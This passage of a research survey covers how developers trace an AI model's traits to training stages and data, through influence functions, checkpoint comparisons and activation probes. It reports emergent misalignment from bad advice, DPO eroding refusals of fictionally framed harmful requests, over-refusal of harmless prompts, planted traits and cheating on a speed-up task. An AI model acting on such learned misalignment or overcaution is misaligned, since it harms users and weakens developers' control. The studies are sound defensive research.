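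Full unrolling needs every intermediate state of the run. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, instead divides the run into segments, treats curvature and gradients as constant within each one, and multiplies the survival factors of all later segments. They used six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary influence function. The ordinary formula is roughly SOURCE with a single segment and damping equal to 1/(ηK), so SOURCE also replaces the damping constant that users would otherwise have to guess.

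Two of the experiments with SOURCE used a model trained first on several kinds of images and then on one further kind, such as digits rotated by a different angle. The researchers retrained the model many times, each time with a random half of the first-stage data, and compared the finished models with the predictions. SOURCE did well against the other methods, which had to pool the two stages. These image models were small, and the largest model in the study had 120 million parameters.

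Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. Their method goes backwards through the training run, reloading the state and batch of data at each step and adding up how each example affected the result through that step. They tested it by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and comparing the true losses with the predicted ones. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on instruction data and dropped 1 per cent of it, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, which compresses gradients, did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25.

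These numbers are the best evidence that influence can be predicted accurately, and also that the usual approximations can fail badly. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every random choice, so their predictions apply to one particular run, whereas a developer planning the next model cares about the average over seeds. Estimating that average would mean repeating the work over several runs, which takes several times the compute. The predictions also require training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data's weights, and under many standard recipes it does not. A simple remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the starting point, but then the data in those steps get no scores.

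Each query takes three to five times as much compute as the training run itself, but measuring a trait doesn't have to take many passes. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, so an investigator who wants a student's average tendency to refuse over 1,000 prompts needs only one pass. The paper's own methods, MAGE and SPELL, are for getting separate scores for many queries with fewer passes than queries.

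None of these experiments includes DPO or RL. Unrolling could in principle handle DPO by tracking the reference model as well as the student. RL is harder because a different SFT stage would have changed the rollouts, while a backward pass through the recorded rollouts would treat them as fixed.

### Scores for a trait

A trait such as flattery is not a single answer, and scores for a single answer can go astray. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a model that advised a user to take violent revenge, in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues instead take a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks the trait, v, and calculate the influence on the activation along it:

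score = (gradient of the activation along v) · H⁻¹g

For the same reply, this pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence was tested on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on four datasets that were half harmful and half benign, then retrained after the highest-scoring examples were removed. Concept Influence separated the harmful from the benign data better than ordinary influence functions for all four datasets and both traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

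Much simpler methods sometimes did as well. One of them, the vector filter, measures only how strongly an example's own text activates the trait direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, against about 20 minutes for Concept Influence, and gave the best result on a set of real conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on the whole set raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and an evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent that the filter rated safest also reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. But the filter sometimes failed completely on mathematical solutions that contained mistakes, where the text looks nothing like the trait. An investigator tracing a trait through several stages often has to work with such text.

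Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a harder version of the problem, in which every training example is harmful and the aim is to find the most influential ones. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which a judge model rated about 45 per cent of its answers to 44 varied questions as misaligned. Because the judge's ratings have no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, calculated the gradient of each answer's probability, and weighted it by how far its rating was from the average for that question.

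Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data. Removing the 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the lowest raised it to almost 55. Removing a random 20 per cent hardly changed it. When the researchers sorted the data into tenths by score and trained a model on each, the rate rose with the score, from about 20 percentage points below that of a random tenth to about 20 points above. A classifier that rates how harmful a text is did less well on this data, because all of it was harmful, so the scores contain information that reading the examples for harm would miss. The researchers could not explain what that information is. The influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data on those qualities worked less well than using the scores.

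Both studies also show how much the scores depend on choices unrelated to the data. Paulo and colleagues found that scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 when the same model was trained with different seeds. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores still worked, but generally less well than using Olmo's own. A small proxy model may therefore give poor scores for a large student. Kowal and colleagues found that even on the same model, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and less on the medical one.

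### Adding up a teacher's examples

To attribute a disposition to a teacher, an investigator has to add up the influence scores of all the examples that teacher wrote. This requires a record of who wrote each example. Because the formula is linear, the investigator can compute the scores once and use them to predict the effect of removing any group of examples, including those from each teacher.

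Grouping can also make noisy scores more useful. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, every method's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed only one example, because the randomness of training easily hides so small an effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, likewise found scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of the pretraining data support which abilities in Olmo 3 7B. They combined the scores over 576 regions of the corpus, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. According to the Allen Institute's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), the team sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents and repeated the analysis for four benchmarks.

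The regions that mattered for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, included literature, writing on social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. For the other three benchmarks, technical documentation and science writing mattered more. As a check, Matlin and colleagues made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents by training it further to undo their effect. Its SocialIQA score fell more than when it unlearned random literary documents. They call this partial causal validation, which seems right, since unlearning documents is not the same as never having trained on them. The same kind of check worked on two other open models, but their maps of influential regions were different.

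A teacher's examples could take the place of a region in such an analysis, but the sums become less reliable as the teacher's share of the data grows. The influence function describes what happens near the original dataset, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that even exact scores predicted less well as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent. A main teacher may have written most of an SFT set. The sums may also be unreliable for smaller shares, because all the deletions in the MAGIC tests were random. For example, DeepSeek R1's safety answers are under 4 per cent of Olmo 3 Think's SFT examples, but deleting them may leave almost no similar examples, while deleting 4 per cent at random would leave plenty.

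Influence functions fail most clearly when examples are redundant. In the bad-advice experiment, a random 5 per cent of the data produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. Small changes to the size of the full set therefore barely affect the misalignment rate, so the influence scores of all 5,900 examples should add up to very little. Yet removing all of the examples would lower the rate by about 40 points, to the starting model's level of under 5 per cent. An investigator who relied on the total score would wrongly conclude that the dataset did not cause the misalignment.

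Because of the same weakness, influence scores miss interactions between teachers. If predictions add, each teacher's Shapley value equals the sum of its scores, regardless of the other teachers. In the invented case where either teacher A or teacher B alone is enough to produce a trait, scores that correctly predicted the fall from removing each one would predict a fall of 6 points from removing both, but the actual fall is 30. Influence scores can replace many training runs, but not the one that removes both teachers.

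Judges and filters don't write examples, so an investigator has no example scores to add up for them. In DPO, each example has a chosen answer from one teacher and a rejected answer from another. Its gradient is the difference between a term for each answer, so the score can be split mathematically between the two teachers. Neither part corresponds to a training run that a developer could do, because DPO needs both answers to make a comparison.

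The summed scores for teacher A's answers predict only the effect of removing those answers. To predict the effect of replacing them with teacher C's answers to the same prompts, the investigator can include C's answers with a weight of zero and calculate their scores too. The predicted effect of the swap is then the effect of removing A's answers plus the effect of adding C's. None of these studies tests such a prediction, and replacing a whole teacher is again a large change, while the formula describes small ones.

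### Behind the teacher's text

Even a correct sum of influences across stages traces a student's behavior back only to the text the teacher wrote. Suppose DeepSeek R1's answers made a student too cautious, and an auditor wants to know which of R1's own training data were responsible. The chain of derivatives stops at R1's answers because they consist of discrete tokens. A slight change to the teacher's parameters usually leaves a sampled token unchanged, but occasionally replaces it with a quite different one.

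The probabilities of the tokens do change smoothly, however, so the calculation can go through them:

effect on the student = average over the teacher's possible texts of (effect of the text on the student) × (change in the text's log-probability)

For example, if a teacher answers a prompt cautiously half the time, but would do so 49 per cent of the time without one of its own training examples, then the expected effect of removing that example on the student is one hundredth of the effect of replacing a cautious answer with an ordinary one. Paulo and colleagues used the same method to work with a judge's ratings. A stable average requires many sampled texts, including ones the teacher could have written but didn't, and a separate estimate of how each would have affected the student.

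The calculation also requires the teacher's weights and training data. The Allen Institute has released both for OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, which wrote exercises for Olmo 3's long-context stage, so an outsider could attempt the calculation for that teacher. Only OpenAI could attempt it for GPT-4.1, which wrote answers for the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct.

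## Comparing the model before and after each stage

An auditor who has the saved checkpoints can give each one the same test and see when the trait appears, which is simpler than computing influence scores. If a student refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests after midtraining, 25 per cent after SFT and 26 per cent after DPO, the trait appeared during SFT. This needs no new training runs, so outsiders can do it whenever a developer releases intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

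A stage's contribution is the difference between the finished student and a finished student trained without that stage. Comparing the checkpoints just before and after the stage measures something different, because later training might remove refusals that appeared during the stage, or might have produced them anyway. The two measures agree only for the last stage, where the checkpoint before it is the finished student trained without it.

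### Supervised fine-tuning sets most values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values of four base models through training, using Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The test has 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

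Two numbers describe how a stance changes during a stage:

drift magnitude = average probability of the stance at the end − average probability at the start

drift time = steps until the stance is close to its highest or lowest level / total steps

"Close" means within the 95 per cent confidence interval of that extreme. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. The run had about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so the change was nearly complete by the first checkpoint. SFT on Alpaca, a dataset written by OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, hardly changed the neutral share and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

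Both results match the training data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 per cent were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5. Their explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their teachers, so the comparison doesn't show what the student would have learned if another teacher had answered WildChat's prompts.

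Refusal also appears early in other model families. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that base checkpoints almost never refuse, while their instruction-tuned versions refuse reliably.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tests how much the stages after SFT add. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT mixture and compared them with the production models. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on how often they refused harmless requests that look harmful, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm. They also scored similarly on their choices in dilemmas about alignment and their handling of 50,000 prompts from real users.

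The SFT-only models skipped every later stage, so the comparison measures the combined effect of those stages, which is small on these tests. Individual stages could still have had large effects that partly or fully cancelled out.

The team does not extend the result to other model families and notes that it may change in future versions of Gemini. It also warns that many of the problems flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. One reader asked how the pretraining-only versions scored, because without those scores nobody can tell how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. Others asked whether the SFT data and settings matched those of the production models, and whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with special instructions. Another reader suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak, or that the tests miss the traits RL affects. If so, the result describes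 these two models well but is a poor guide to what RL can do.

### Preference optimisation and the contrast between answers

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then uses RL with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO has no reference model and trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed margin.

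They conclude that preference optimisation with these datasets hardly changes a model's values. Their figures for UltraFeedback mostly support this. On abortion and immigration, no stance moved by more than 18 points. But support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, more than SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. They also read the low drift times as a sign that any change came early, but a stance that barely moves is close to its extreme value from the start, so its drift time would be low anyway.

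Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take almost the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test it, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always chosen in one version of the data and always rejected in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, moved towards the chosen stance.

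| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Climate action | Support | 5 | 44 | 24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | 4 | 57 | 2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | 30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | 14 | 81 | −1 |

DPO can override what SFT taught if the chosen and rejected answers differ enough. It made a mostly neutral model's answers support or oppose abortion, depending only on which answers the researchers marked as chosen.

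The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to PPO's penalty and SimPO's margin, and found that weakening the penalty let PPO move values further. But they also trained PPO and SimPO with a learning rate 20 times lower than DPO's, which may explain part of the difference. PPO also had large effects on models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, raising opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. The paper gives identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model here, evidently a copying error, so it is unclear which model the 54-point figure describes.

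In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training reverses a value. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. By varying the mixture of answers in SFT, they produced eleven Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints, from one that never sided with the Democrats to one that did so 99 per cent of the time. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought all eleven to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started, and the more partisan checkpoints needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. DPO can change values, but its result depends much more than that of SFT on what the student had already learned.

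### How Olmo 3's values changed

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) seems to contradict *Value Drifts*, because it found large changes in values during ordinary DPO. It follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct through five checkpoints: the base model, the Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint that Instruct training starts from, and the Instruct model after SFT, DPO and RL.

The test has 43,960 queries, and each forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as mental health sensitivity or playfulness and humour. For each query, Claude 4 Opus had written sample answers that range from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it. A judge model compares Olmo's answer with these samples and places it on a scale from 0 to 6 for both values. The value with the higher position wins. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then turns the wins and losses into a score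 s for each value:

probability that value i beats value j = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

A value one point ahead of another wins about 73 per cent of the time. The scores are relative, so a value can drop in the ranking just because others rose.

The ranking changed most during the Instruct model's SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT, and least during RL. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. The study suggests that RL changed little because programs alone decided the rewards, but this explanation is at best incomplete, because Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen3 32B judged chat answers at that stage.

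In a separate study, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a more direct test. They gave Olmo 3 checkpoints two sets of harmful requests and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answers. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0 per cent of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 8.9 per cent after Think SFT and 3.0 per cent after Instruct SFT. DPO raised the share, and RL then lowered it to 3.9 per cent. On AILuminate, the share fell from 35.4 per cent to 13.8 and then 4.8 over the same two SFT stages, but it was 9.8 per cent for the finished model.

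Both studies show safety rising in SFT and falling in DPO, but which round of SFT mattered more depends on how the change is measured. The value ranking changed more during Instruct SFT, while the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell by 30 points during Think SFT and by only 6 during Instruct SFT.

### Refusal as a confounder

Much of the apparent change in Olmo's values may be a change in how often it refuses. The sample answers that best express some values are refusals. For instance, a model that strongly favours intellectual property rights declines the request. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives each value a refusal score, which is the share of its top-rated sample answers that are refusals. For many of the 12 leading models in the original test, this score correlates strongly with the value ranking, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.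 If a model starts refusing more often, many of its values can therefore move in the ranking at once, which looks like a change of character.

To reduce the problem, the researchers built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, and included no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in values on this test still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. This suggests that refusal is the most visible sign of a broader tendency towards caution.

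### Predicting the change from the data

A developer who could predict a dataset's effect on a model's values could find problems before training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict this effect for DPO from the student's internal activations. For each preference pair, the researchers subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They average these differences over the dataset and take the dot product of the average with a direction for each value, which they get from sample answers that express that value. They then rank the values by dot product, from the one predicted to rise most to the one predicted to fall most.

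*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels), an earlier version of the work, reported a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes during Olmo's DPO. That is high for a method that requires no training. But the paper also found that most of the actual change came from Olmo refusing less, and suggested that the method was probably just detecting this.

The later study covers more models and datasets and also tries gradients and text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model. Most of the correlations were positive. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. With narrow data, the text alone could be misleading. For example, training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, and activations predicted this moderately well but embeddings did not. Using 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions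 to using all of it, so the relevant leanings seem to be spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in a few examples. The researchers nevertheless call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive", which seems fair because one broad leaning towards or away from refusal could explain much of the success.

The method predicted that DPO on HH-Harmless, the part of HH-RLHF about harmful requests, would make Olmo safer, because the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. Olmo became less safe, which the researchers attribute to even the chosen answers being far less safe than those Olmo would have given itself. A reader of *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tentatively suggested a similar explanation for the damage done in Olmo's own DPO stage, where other models wrote some of the preference pairs. The reader thought pairs closer to the student's own answers would have done less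 damage.

### Can contrast explain the disagreement?

*Value Drifts* found that ordinary preference data hardly changes a model's values, while the Olmo studies found that DPO reduced safety. The simplest explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers contrasted more in Olmo's pairs. In *Value Drifts*, DPO had much larger effects on the same SFT model when the two answers took opposite sides, which is good evidence that contrast matters. The evidence for Olmo is indirect, because the average difference between its chosen and rejected answers predicted which values would rise or fall, but nobody has measured the contrast in Olmo's pairs and in UltraFeedback with the same method.

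Both studies used HH-RLHF, and their results suggest that the amount of contrast in a dataset depends on the trait. In *Value Drifts*, training on it barely changed stances on abortion. In the Olmo study, DPO on its harmlessness data made the model less safe. Two answers to a harmful request can easily take the same stance on abortion while one gives more dangerous help, so a dataset may have almost no contrast on political questions but plenty on refusal.

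The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. *Value Drifts* counts a refusal as a neutral answer. On UltraFeedback, the share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points across all three topics and all three methods. If many of those neutral answers were refusals, as they were in WildChat, preference optimisation may have made the models in both studies refuse less. Running both tests on the same DPO checkpoints would show whether it did.

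Contrast can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Olmo experiments, training on a subset of the DPO pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped changed the values more than training with the original labels. The contrast was the same size, but it now pushed Olmo further toward the caution that SFT had already taught it.

### What a date leaves out

Comparing the model before and after each stage can show which stage changed it, but not which teacher caused the change. The preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from several teachers. Any of those teachers could have lowered the model's safety, and so could the way the team combined their outputs. Separating these possible causes requires new training runs, such as the teacher swaps in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*.

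Comparing checkpoints before and after a stage also doesn't show what the same stage would have done to a different checkpoint. Liu and colleagues point out that a single sequence of checkpoints can't separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited, so they compared five sequences of methods. For example, RL hardly changed the values of Olmo 3's Instruct model, but the Allen Institute also released Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to RL. Latif and colleagues found that these models' rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3 per cent after RL for instruction-following to 55.7 per cent after RL on general tasks, compared with 39.0 per cent for the base model. These runs used different data from the Instruct model's RL, so the comparison isn't clean, but they show that RL can have large effects on a model that has not been through SFT.

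Testing the model before and after each stage also misses any trait that no one thought to test for. The Allen Institute (Ai2) describes an unexpected result from the interpretability company Goodfire's analysis of Olmo's preference data. Preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change that no ordinary set of safety tests would have found.

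The base model is the hardest checkpoint to test because it may continue a question with more questions or an unrelated web page. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer. Even so, a judge may find no stance in a rambling continuation, and then a value the base model already had will seem to appear during SFT.

There is good evidence that base models have such values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that models trained to score answers inherit value biases from the language models they start from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in the pretraining data affect how well aligned the model is, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it.

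A better way to look for hidden traits is to give different base models the same later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) split one pretraining run into branches that differed only in their final stretch of data, then gave every branch the same SFT and DPO. After DPO, the branches differed in how readily they refused. Comparing checkpoints within one branch could have shown refusals changing during DPO, but the difference between the branches came from pretraining.

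## Finding and deleting the examples responsible

Comparing checkpoints can show that a trait appeared during SFT or DPO, but a developer who wants to remove it also needs to know which examples to change. The usual check is to score every training example for how much it probably contributed to the trait, delete the highest-scoring ones, retrain from the same starting checkpoint and measure the trait again. If the highest-scoring examples were responsible, the trait should weaken more than it does after deleting the same number of examples at random.

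The random comparison is needed because deleting data shortens training, which can weaken a trait by itself. Repeating some of the remaining examples also guards against this by keeping the number of training steps the same. When Paulo and colleagues did this in their experiments with bad advice, the results hardly changed.

### How to score an example

Most alternatives to influence functions score examples using the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. Averaging a layer's activations over all the tokens gives one vector for the whole text. When texts differ in some quality, such as whether they refuse a request, their vectors tend to differ in a consistent direction.

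In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri use this to score preference pairs:

1. Collect prompts that the student answers differently before and after DPO.
2. Run the checkpoint from before DPO over both answers, and subtract its activations for the earlier answer from those for the later one.
3. Average these differences over the prompts to get a direction for the behaviour, b.
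4. For each training pair, subtract the same checkpoint's activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one to get a difference, d.
5. Score the pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (length of b × length of d)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with b equal to (3, 4) and d equal to (4, 3). The score would be 24/25, or 0.96. If the other answer had been chosen, d would be (−4, −3) and the score would be −0.96. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the highest score in the study was only about 0.59.

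SFT data has no rejected answers to subtract, so in a 2026 study of Olmo 3, Rosser and Lee instead measure how a document's activations differ between the model before SFT and the student after it. The document scores highly if that difference points the same way as the average difference on prompts that bring out the trait. Kowal and colleagues tested another method, projection difference, which subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have written, because an example should teach little if the model would already have answered that way, however clearly the example shows the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, mostly to generate those answers, so the method is slower than the vector filter, which skips the subtraction.

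Kowal and colleagues also show how these methods relate to influence functions. In their own Concept Influence formula, they replace both the Hessian and the matrix describing how parameter changes caused by a training example carry over to the test prompt with identity matrices. This leaves only the trait direction multiplied by the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They treat that gradient as roughly the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer, a step that is closer to an analogy than a derivation. The simplifications also made projection difference less reliable than influence functions on the flawed mathematical solutions, where the vector filter sometimes failed too.

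A probe is a simple classifier fitted to activations. Rosser and Lee had Olmo 3 32B write some answers that strongly showed a trait and others that strongly lacked it, then fitted a probe to separate the two groups. A training document's score is how far its average activations lie along the probe's direction. (Goodfire also calls its averaged direction a probe.)

The remaining method is to have a language-model judge read every example. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash rate each document from −5 to 5 against a description of the trait. They told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference or excessive hedging, because a document on an unrelated topic might still teach the trait. A judge needs no access to the student's activations, but it was the most expensive method in both studies.

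### A loss of refusals in OLMo 2

Goodfire tested its method on a fault that nobody had planted. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, but only when they were phrased in a particular way. Both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused plainer versions. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

To find the direction for this behaviour, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that only the DPO checkpoint complied with, and only when they were specially phrased. As a check, they added the direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations as it answered. The SFT checkpoint then complied with many more of the specially phrased requests, but hardly any more of the plain ones.

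The researchers then scored all 378,000 preference pairs. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs it was the other way round. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent on 120 prompts from real users. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent. One would expect swapping to reduce harmful answers more than deletion, because the swapped pairs train the student to refuse.

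Deletion did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction-following scores, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. Activation scores worked better than a judge or a gradient-based method when the researchers deleted 30,000 pairs, but worse when they deleted the smallest number they tried. Once the direction was available, scoring the whole dataset with activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

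The researchers also tried to trace the fault to particular teachers. Twenty models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with the highest grade, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. The researchers identified the four models whose chosen answers appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then deleted every pair containing an answer from any of the four. This reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent.

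That is a larger reduction than 63 per cent, but it probably required deleting much more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37 per cent of the pairs would include at least one of the four. The evidence against these four models is also weak, because the researchers tried four ways of scoring the pairs and each identified a different set of four.

The grader may also be responsible for the fault. Swapping the labels removed most of it, even though this left the teachers' answers unchanged and altered only which one counted as chosen. GPT-4o, the grader, had given the compliant answers higher grades, so a developer who replaced the four models but kept the grader could see the same fault return.

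### Predicting the effect before training

Goodfire's first method needs a known fault and a student that already has it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to find faults in a preference dataset before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For each pair, they compare how active every feature is in the chosen and rejected answers. They group features that tend to occur together and look for kinds of pairs in which a group is much more common in either the chosen or the rejected answers. DPO should strengthen concepts that are more common in the chosen answers.

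They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the data used for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 preference pairs. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the groups of features changed during DPO. For changes limited to one kind of prompt, they accounted for 58 per cent, partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. These figures are impressive for a method that needs no DPO run, but the researchers measured the changes with the same features, on prompts from the same dataset, so they don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

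One prediction was that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards, and standard tests confirmed it in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the work, traces part of the loss to pairs in which a fictional setting makes a harmful request look acceptable, and the chosen answer goes along with the fiction while the rejected one refuses. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that the team could tell which part of the process had caused an effect by changing one component and comparing the result with the official Olmo checkpoints.

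Other faults were too specific for ordinary tests to catch. DPO made the student add links to its answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. It also made the student praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its overall level of flattery hardly changed.

Finding a fault was easier than fixing it. For safeguards, the most consistent fix was to subtract a score for the unwanted concept from the reward that DPO implicitly gives each answer:

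new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

A larger λ pushes harder against the concept, so this method can do more than remove an unwanted behavior the model learned. The fixes worked less well on the narrower faults. Of four that the team tried to correct, only invented links became significantly rarer, and they were still more common than before DPO.

One of the four was a willingness to write crude fan fiction. The researchers searched the DPO data for matching pairs and deleted them, but DPO still made the student somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a substantially larger cluster of similar stories in Olmo's SFT data. They suggest that the student had already learned this behavior in SFT, and that other, loosely related pairs strengthened it in DPO. If they are right, deletion failed because it covered only one of the two stages.

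Bhalla and colleagues also tested the method by planting traits. They rewrote the SFT answers to 5 per cent of prompts and wrote new DPO pairs for another 5 per cent, after which one student mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Removing the responsible tokens from the DPO data worked fairly well for goblins, which appear as particular words, but less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness or formality.

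Related traits are hard to change separately. When the team tried to reduce bold text alone, the student often used fewer tables, emojis and dashes as well. Many of the classifiers apparently detected a general style rather than bold text itself.

### Habits learned from particular datasets

Some odd behaviours have simple causes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, and that students learn accidental patterns within each chunk. They studied Tülu 3, a series of open models trained from Llama 3.1 on SFT data that includes about 940,000 prompts.

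Their tracing tool, TURF, uses written descriptions rather than activations. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every answer, and the tool groups similar prompt features. Given a bad answer from the finished student, TURF picks out the features that make the answer bad and finds the 1,000 training answers with the most similar features. It then counts the prompt features those examples share. A shared feature that also appears in the prompt that produced the bad answer is the likely trigger.

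Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unnecessary computer code. Of the 1,000 training examples that TURF retrieved, 831 had prompts in elaborate, formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Counts like these show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues checked two of the habits by retraining. One habit is that Tülu 3 ends its answers to certain two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples link this phrase with the two-part format, and a student trained without the phrase never used it.

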